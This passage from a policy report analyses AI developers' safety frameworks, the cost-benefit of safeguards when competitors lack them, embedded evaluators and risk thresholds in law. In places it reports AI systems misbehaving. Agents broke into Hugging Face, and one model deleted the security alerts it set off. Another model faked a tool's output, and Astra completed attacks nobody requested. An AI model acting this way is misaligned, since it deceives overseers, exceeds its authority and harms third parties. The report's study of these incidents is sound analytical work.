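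Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The November delay is some evidence against his prediction, because no rule required it and Amodei called the delays costly. However, six weeks is short for an "extended period". Other evidence supports Mowshowitz. He reports that companies have let embedded evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion and then act on it.

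GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it more closely. It compares three choices Anthropic had. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, but the company believed it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, but that would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers the last choice, but fears that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

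It also suggests promises that Anthropic could have made without putting the company at risk, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level of ability. Cotton-Barratt's comment period is another. A company loses little by keeping such promises even if a model turns out to be harmless, so it has little reason to bias its findings or break the promises under pressure. They can't assure anyone that the company would stop if a model were truly dangerous, and Anthropic no longer offers that assurance.

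## Is a safeguard worth its cost if competitors do without it?

A developer's classifiers can work perfectly and still prevent few attacks, because someone its model refuses can use another company's model. Once an unprotected model of equal ability is available, a second one may add almost no risk. Protecting the second model would then have almost no benefit, but the safeguards would cost the same.

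Attackers can already choose models with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests compared the models' safeguards, so they don't show whether Grok would help an attacker as much as Fable could.

### Three developers

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and attackers using them would kill an expected 90 people a year if no model had safeguards. Each attacker first tries a model at random. Protected models have classifiers that stop every attacker. One in ten of the attackers they stop gives up, and the rest move to an unprotected model if there is one.

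| Developers with classifiers | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented by the latest to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – |
| One | 87 | 3 |
| Two | 84 | 3 |
| Three | 0 | 84 |

If classifiers cost each developer $48 million a year and a life is worth $14.2 million, the first two developers to run them each prevent $43 million of harm, $5 million less than they each spend. The third prevents $1.19 billion. Together the three spend $144 million to prevent $1.28 billion of harm, but any one of them would conclude that its own classifiers weren't worth running if its two rivals had none.

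The answer changes if a developer considers that its rivals might adopt classifiers too. If the chance that both rivals will do so is at least one in 200, the expected benefit of the developer's own classifiers covers their $48 million cost. For a safeguard that costs each developer $400 million, the chance has to be nearly one in three. Rivals' lack of protection is therefore a serious objection only when the safeguard is expensive.

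### The clauses in company policies

Several companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if competitors do without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London research institute GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

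| Company | What its policy said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
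| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to other tools, including models whose weights are public |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It had to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous and less protected, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also had to stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government for regulation.

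Anthropic's 2023 policy was nearly the opposite. It did not count other companies' models, and Anthropic would have used its exception for extreme emergencies only in consultation with governments. In the three-developer example, all three adopt classifiers and nobody dies if everyone follows the 2023 rule, while none of them adopts classifiers if everyone counts rivals' models. But if only one developer follows the 2023 rule, it spends $5 million more than its classifiers are worth, and with a costlier safeguard it could waste hundreds of millions.

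Other industries commonly compare a product's safety with that of existing products, though usually not with the worst competitor's. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

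Courts may also reject the argument that a safeguard is pointless if competitors do without it. If a worker gets sick after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease, each mine's owner can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together. A developer that had installed a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

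### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little to the total risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would have even more trouble judging a model it had not built. A rival may keep its safeguards secret or exaggerate its model's abilities in publicity. Public tests such as FAR.AI's make it easier to compare resistance to jailbreaks, but they reveal much less about how well companies secure model weights.

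The total risk may also rise even if the company is right about its rival. Attackers may not know which model is least protected and may use the most famous one instead. Switching can be difficult, particularly from a company's chat service to a model that users must run on their own computers. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. In the example, one in ten attackers gave up when refused. If a third did, the first developer's classifiers would prevent 10 deaths a year instead of 3. Preventing 10 deaths is worth $142 million, so the classifiers would pay for themselves without help from rivals.

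Even if each company's decision to relax a safeguard is correct, the combined increase in risk can be large. Suppose six companies each relax a safeguard once, and each change raises the total risk by 5%, which the company making it considers small. Together, the six changes raise the total by 34%. If each company does this every six months for two years, the total more than triples. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect and warn that it may go unnoticed when no regulator monitors the total. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow such a race, but a third company could then point to OpenAI's lowered standard to justify lowering its own.

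### What a lead of a few months is worth

When the leading developer releases a model, no competitor matches it for a while. The model's safeguards are most valuable in that period, before someone else offers the same abilities without them. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is the most lasting substitute because its developer can't recall the copies and users can remove its refusal training.

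Suppose a new model is the first that could enable the attacks in the example, and attackers would kill 90 people in the year after its release, with the deaths spread evenly over the months. All the attackers try this model first. Once an equally capable model without safeguards is available, nine in ten of the attackers blocked by the classifiers switch to it.

| Months until an unprotected equal appears | Deaths prevented in the first year | Value |
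|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $128 million |
| 3 | 29 | $415 million |
| 6 | 50 | $703 million |
| 12 | 90 | $1.28 billion |

A safeguard is worth about a third as much when the developer leads its competitors by three months as when it leads by twelve. That is easily enough to justify spending $48 million on classifiers, but barely enough to justify a $400 million safeguard. Frequent releases make safeguards more worthwhile, because a developer that keeps improving its models always has some abilities that nobody else offers. But an attacker needs only enough ability for the attack, so once an unprotected model reaches that level, protecting a better one achieves much less.

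A safeguard that delays misuse by a few months does more good if people use that time to strengthen defenses. In cybersecurity, defenders can use an early, restricted release to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. In biology, a few months is probably too short to extend DNA screening to companies that don't do it, so the safeguard may only postpone the danger.

### Safeguards that do not depend on rivals

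A company is still responsible for containing its own agents, even if its competitors don't contain theirs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have been no better off if another company's agents had been just as badly isolated.

The risk of AI agents escaping control adds up across companies. If each of two companies has a 1% chance of losing control of its agents, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Containment at the first company lowers that total by nearly one percentage point, whether or not the second contains its agents. Rivals greatly reduce this benefit only if they are extremely dangerous. If someone else's agents had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, containing one's own would lower the total risk by half a percentage point. Williams and colleagues think several escaped models could be worse than the sum of their separate risks, because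 they might exchange code or strategies.

Safeguards against accidents that grow with the number of users are also useful even if competitors do without them. A model that gives dangerous health advice harms its users whether or not another company's model is equally bad. Securing a model's weights does little against weapons makers if an equally capable model is free to download, but the limits on outgoing data that are part of this security still hinder a model that tries to copy itself out.

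### Going first

A classifier may not be worth its cost if only one company adopts it, and a long pause can also do harm if customers and investors move to less careful developers. METR's 2023 scheme had an escape clause for this situation, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes. A company could keep building more powerful models if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and believed that rivals posed unacceptable risks. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

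Karnofsky no longer expects such an announcement to cause productive alarm. He thinks that in the grey zone it would mostly teach other developers that they can drop promises that become inconvenient. He also says that some companies close behind the leaders, which he declines to name, would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer joint restraint to a race.

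If he is right, rivals are unlikely to copy an expensive safeguard, and the example shows that such a safeguard is justified only if they are likely to. His argument is a much weaker objection to classifiers, which need only a one in 200 chance of being copied. Companies can also influence one another in ways that require less sacrifice, such as publishing Risk Reports, which Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare. Under the new RSP, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must report how its abilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public.

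### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested whether one company's example changes what others do. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

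In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive much of the access its employees have and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish.

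OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is much narrower. It consists of pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on one subject, OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people on site for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

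In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's embedded evaluation pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

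So Anthropic's example led OpenAI to make a promise within a day and deliver part of it within about two months. The Hugging Face break-in may explain this as much as Anthropic's example does. A company has a commercial reason to spend on safety until another dollar would earn more elsewhere, and a public failure raises the return on safety spending because the company then risks lost customers, lawsuits and regulation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, citing the break-in as one of 80 incidents. OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

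This commercial demand probably helps most with safeguards that work whether or not rivals adopt them. OpenAI's pilots focus on misaligned models and how to monitor them, where its failures had embarrassed it, rather than on biological misuse. Demand driven by visible failures could also fade if safeguards prevent those failures. Developers can sustain some of that demand by publishing failures from closed tests, as OpenAI did when its models escaped from its new offline environments.

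The White House accord may spread outside review further than either company's example has. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to meet minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The shared deadline weakens the excuse that competitors do without such safeguards, at least among these six. But the accord is voluntary, no Chinese developer is on the list, and a company could meet the deadline with an auditor that has reasons to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded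 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

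## At what point should heavier requirements begin?

Even if a government requires the same safeguards of every competitor, it still has to decide which models need them. Any threshold will impose unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models and leave some dangerous ones without protection. An earlier threshold makes the first mistake more common and the second less common, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does.

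### The probability that justifies a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard averts a loss of *B*, and if the model is harmless, it averts nothing. With *p* as the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguard averts *p* × *B* on average, so it is worth running when

*p* > *C* / *B*

In this rule, *B* is the loss to everyone. A company that considers only its own finances when deciding whether to declare its model dangerous uses the same rule with a smaller *B*.

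A hypothetical model, if dangerous, creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, or $1.42 billion at the US value of $14.2 million per life. If the average attack would kill 2.5 million people, the expected loss is $35.5 billion a year. The table assumes that each safeguard would stop every attack.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Trigger if an attack kills 100,000 | Trigger if it kills 2.5 million |
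|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest classifiers | $48 million | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| An invented safeguard of middling cost | $400 million | 28% | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's first classifiers, at 2026 volumes | $1.13 billion | 80% | 3.2% |

If a whole package of safeguards has a single threshold, the cheap ones will start too late or the expensive ones too early. Developers can't separate the safeguards completely, because classifiers achieve little if thieves can steal the model's weights. But they can introduce the cheap safeguards at a much lower probability of danger than the rest.

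Developers see a model's test score, not the probability that it is dangerous, so they also need to know how often dangerous models get a given score. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and a test misclassifies some of the models.

| Test score | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this score is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 45 | 64% |
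| Middle | 19 | 315 | 5.7% |
| Low | 1 | 540 | 0.2% |

If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the $48 million classifiers are worth running on every model with a middle or high score, and the $400 million safeguard only on those with a high score. The classifiers are worth running on models with a middle score even though 94% of those models would be harmless. If an attack would kill 2.5 million, the classifiers are worth running even on models with a low score, because the test misses one dangerous model in 100.

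### A 10% chance that the next model is dangerous

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with four times the compute of its last one, and its researchers estimate a 10% chance that the new model will cross a danger threshold. Whether 10% is low enough to proceed depends on what the developer would do differently.

If the model has a 10% probability of being dangerous, the developer should plan to release it with the latest classifiers, unless tests on the finished model bring that probability below 3.4%. The developer should also start building any safeguard it lacks that takes a long time to build. Suppose starting before the tests could waste $20 million, while finishing the safeguard late would delay a dangerous model and cost $1 billion. Starting now is then worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

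Stopping training is harder to justify. A three-month pause that cost $1 billion and gave the developer time to finish the missing safeguards would be worthwhile at probabilities above 70% if an attack would kill 100,000 people, and above 2.8% if it would kill 2.5 million. Whether to stop at a 10% probability therefore depends on how many people the worst attacks would kill, which is among the least certain inputs. The developer can usually spend less by continuing to train, testing the model partway through, and restricting access to the weights until the results arrive.

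A developer can't safely ignore a 10% chance of danger at every release, even if each model looks like a small step from the one before. If every new model has a fresh 10% chance of being the first dangerous one, there is a 34% chance that a dangerous model will appear within four releases, and a more than 50% chance within seven.

### Safety buffers

A safety buffer sets the alarm below the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and it has to be large enough to cover the gap between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the alarm at a sixth of the compute at which danger was expected. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below the alarm and is next tested at four times as much compute. That is just under two-thirds of the danger level, which is still early enough to catch the problem. With a threefold buffer,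 the second test could come at almost a third more compute than the danger level.

In the worst case, the margin is only 1.5x. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that margin would last about two months, while the full sixfold buffer would last about nine. Two months is enough time for a developer to switch on an existing classifier, but not to build strong security from scratch.

A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed lighter safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic had not yet determined that they were, it had to apply the higher standard. A developer under this rule has to keep showing that its model is far enough below the thresholds, whereas a simple threshold lets it use light safeguards until someone shows that the model is dangerous.

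One objection to buffers is that they only change when a company switches from light safeguards to heavy ones. However early the threshold is set, the company has to install heavy safeguards around a model that has just reached it, while staff learn new procedures. It would be safer to have the heavy safeguards already running when a model reaches the threshold.

If the buffer is reliable, the switch to heavier requirements happens while the model is still harmless, so mistakes in the first few weeks do no damage. The objection matters when nobody knows how wide the buffer is, and Anthropic has admitted that it doesn't know how wide its own is. In that case, the objection is a reason to run the cheap safeguards early and have the expensive ones ready, but it doesn't justify spending $1 billion on a safeguard for a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous.

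### When developers could not rule out danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied heavier safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic did so first, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it found its behaviour more worrying. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that came out at the same time, improved more modestly and did not approach the thresholds, so Anthropic released it under the lighter standard.

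Besides the classifiers and security controls, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a slower monitoring system that reviews conversations afterwards. It can't stop an answer, but it can spend more time on each conversation, so it can find jailbreaks that the classifiers missed and measure how often the classifiers block innocent questions. Anthropic also checked that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

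The best later evidence on models of that period comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial began in June 2025 and used models without safety classifiers. AI did not help novices finish the main tasks, but the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly close to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold.

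The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 needed the heavier safeguards, but it doesn't make activating them a mistake. Anthropic had to decide based on what it knew in May 2025, before the trial started. Anthropic's costs were also much lower than the $1.13 billion in the table, which combines the overhead of the first classifiers with the far larger volumes of 2026.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two upper levels of ability, High and Critical. As quoted by METR, it requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known biological threat.

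The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. OpenAI reports that it correctly answered four of ten questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions with images. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but some of its mistakes could have set a partly trained person back by months.

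OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent reached High. It argued that its earlier models were already close to that level and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

The safeguards covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answer was safe to show. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content. Its human reviewers could also ban users who sought weapons.

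OpenAI tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, helped people with no background in biology. Their average score on a quiz about abrin, a plant poison, was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and it is weak evidence about the risk without safeguards. The laboratory trial is better evidence about that risk, and it also found at most a modest effect from models of the same period.

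*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without waiting for proof. The post *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, because OpenAI had not said whether the security controls that High requires were in place. A developer can announce a higher rating and apply only the safeguards that outsiders can see.

The third case concerned cyberattacks. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High but expected other models to reach that level soon. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's early-warning tests. It broke into simulated networks in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts it had set off.

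OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, since the simulated networks lack the active defences of a well-protected target. Tests by Irregular, a security company, also gave reasons to doubt that the model had reached High. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's hardest multi-stage scenarios, and in two of three other categories it did about as well as its predecessor. OpenAI classified the model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious and called the model the "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

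OpenAI made these safeguards stricter for users who did riskier things. Anyone with an account could use the model's advanced abilities at first, but people who often did work that could also help an attacker had to verify their identity. OpenAI could also send risky requests to a less capable model. Most programmers would have noticed little. No published test seems to have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but later models were soon much more capable than it was. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February.

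GPT-6 Astra was different because OpenAI was unsure of its rating for only 25 days. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

By then it had direct evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests, in which Astra completed attacks that nobody had asked for, are consistent with the rating.

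OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Those false alarms are easier to defend than the ones in biology, because OpenAI had already seen the model do what the protections were meant to prevent.

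In biology, the precaution has become permanent without the evidence getting much stronger. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models that way. Anthropic could have returned Opus 4 to lighter safeguards but has since promised to maintain ASL-3. This is reasonable where the safeguards have become a small burden. But "cannot rule out" would be a poor permanent rule for burdensome safeguards, because a developer can hardly ever rule out a small chance of danger.

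The stage at which safeguards should begin also depends on the risk. For misuse by customers, release is a sensible starting point, because customers have no access before then. For agents that can break into computers, the developer needs safeguards as soon as it gives the model tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation that lacked the safeguards OpenAI had on its released products at the time. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

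### Cheap tests before expensive safeguards

Many developers are far behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and thorough testing would itself be a heavy requirement for them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for these companies. It uses inexpensive tests to decide whether expensive ones are necessary.

| Stage | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-frontier | The model is behind the leading models of early 2024, scores low on cheap tests of dangerous knowledge, and has no special training on chemical or biological data | Publishes its scores and forecasts how much more compute would take it over the limits |
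| Frontier | Any one of those conditions fails | Tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and again after every fourfold increase in effective compute or at least every six months |
| Hazardous | Thorough tests can't rule out a dangerous ability | Puts the matching security and safeguards in place, and halts until they are ready |

Suppose the cheap tests cost $10,000 and thorough ones cost $235,000, Wilson's estimate for a high-quality set. If one model in ten fails the cheap tests and only those models get the thorough ones, the average cost is $33,500 per model. Testing every model thoroughly would cost about seven times as much.

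The savings depend on the cheap tests missing very few dangerous models. METR therefore recommends setting the limits well below the scores of human experts and leading models. On one test about laboratory protocols, for example, experts scored 79% and GPT-4o 57.4%. But the template leaves the limits blank, so a reluctant company could set them too high. To address this, METR would have the developer publish its scores and discuss them with an outside auditor every three to six months.

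The comparison with early 2024 will also go out of date. Many small models can probably already outperform the best models of that time, and as more do, more harmless models will move to the second stage. Their developers will then have to pay for testing, but they won't need classifiers or secure facilities unless the tests find a danger. A crude first limit does little harm if crossing it leads only to a better test.

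### When to relax a requirement

We can also use the formula *C* / *B* to decide when to drop a safeguard. Better defences elsewhere in society reduce the harm a safeguard can prevent. If screening of DNA orders stopped 80% of the attacks in the first example, *B* would fall from $1.42 billion to $284 million, and the trigger for a $48 million classifier would rise from 3.4% to 17%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would no longer need the classifier.

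Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if defences against the danger improved, much as laboratories can handle a germ with fewer precautions once a treatment exists. It also allowed this if dangerous information became more widely available, unless the source was another company's model.

The second condition is harder to defend. A developer whose model leaks a dangerous fact would benefit if the fact spread by other means. Information on the open web also isn't always equivalent to the same information from a chatbot. A search engine may keep records that help the police find someone planning an attack, and a chatbot that answers the same question without keeping records could make the attacker harder to catch.

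Relaxing a safeguard should require stronger evidence than the formula alone suggests. A developer that wrongly switches off a classifier may discover the mistake only after an attack, whereas keeping the classifier a year too long costs $48 million. Switching it on and off also disrupts customers. A sensible rule would be to keep the safeguard until the probability of danger has stayed clearly below the trigger, perhaps at half of it, through two rounds of tests.

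### Thresholds in law

Legislators need a test that a company can apply before it trains a model, so most start with training compute. Koessler and colleagues consider this a very imperfect measure of risk but an easy one to calculate and forecast. They recommend using it only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look.

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. It gives the developers of these models stricter duties, which must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.

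A fixed compute threshold works less well over time. Suppose that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $40 million today, that the price of computing halves every two years, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at the level of ability that would take 10²⁷ operations to reach today.

| Years from now | Cost of a training run on the line | Compute needed today for the same ability | Dangerous? |
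|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | 10²⁵ | No |
| 2 | $20 million | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 4 | $10 million | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 6 | $5 million | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | Yes |

For about four years, as computing gets cheaper, more and more harmless models from smaller companies cross the threshold. After that, developers can train dangerous models without reaching it. A threshold ten times higher would exempt many of the harmless models, but after about two years developers could train dangerous ones without reaching it. No fixed threshold can exempt harmless models and still cover dangerous ones for long.

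The EU has several ways to correct the threshold. The European Commission can change it, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk is already acceptable. To qualify for a particular risk, a model must score no higher than the reference model on inexpensive benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

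This is probably the best treatment of low-risk models in any of these laws, because the relief depends on evidence about the model itself. But as with any simple test, two models with the same score can differ in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure.

The code also requires developers to plan for models they don't yet have. In the text quoted by METR, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's abilities, including at least one tier that its own model has not reached. A company whose model is harmless today must therefore say in advance which abilities would put a model in a higher tier.

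California's SB 53 uses a higher compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Large developers, those above both, have the fullest duties, while smaller developers above the compute threshold mainly have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic abilities. The law doesn't set those thresholds, so a large developer with a low-risk model must still write a framework, but it has to run classifiers or build a secure facility only if the framework calls for them. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

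New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. An audit costs more than publishing a document, but it could show whether a company follows its own thresholds. This matters a great deal when the law lets companies set those thresholds.

A revenue limit protects small companies from fixed costs that would take a large share of their budgets. But revenue measures how easily a company can pay *C* and doesn't measure *B*. A well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model while exempt because it hadn't sold anything yet, and a large company would face the full set of duties even for a harmless model. The exemption is the more serious problem, since the large company mostly loses some staff time. Legislators could fix it by applying the revenue limit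 only to paperwork and requiring any developer above the compute line to run inexpensive tests for dangerous abilities, with heavier duties if the model fails them.
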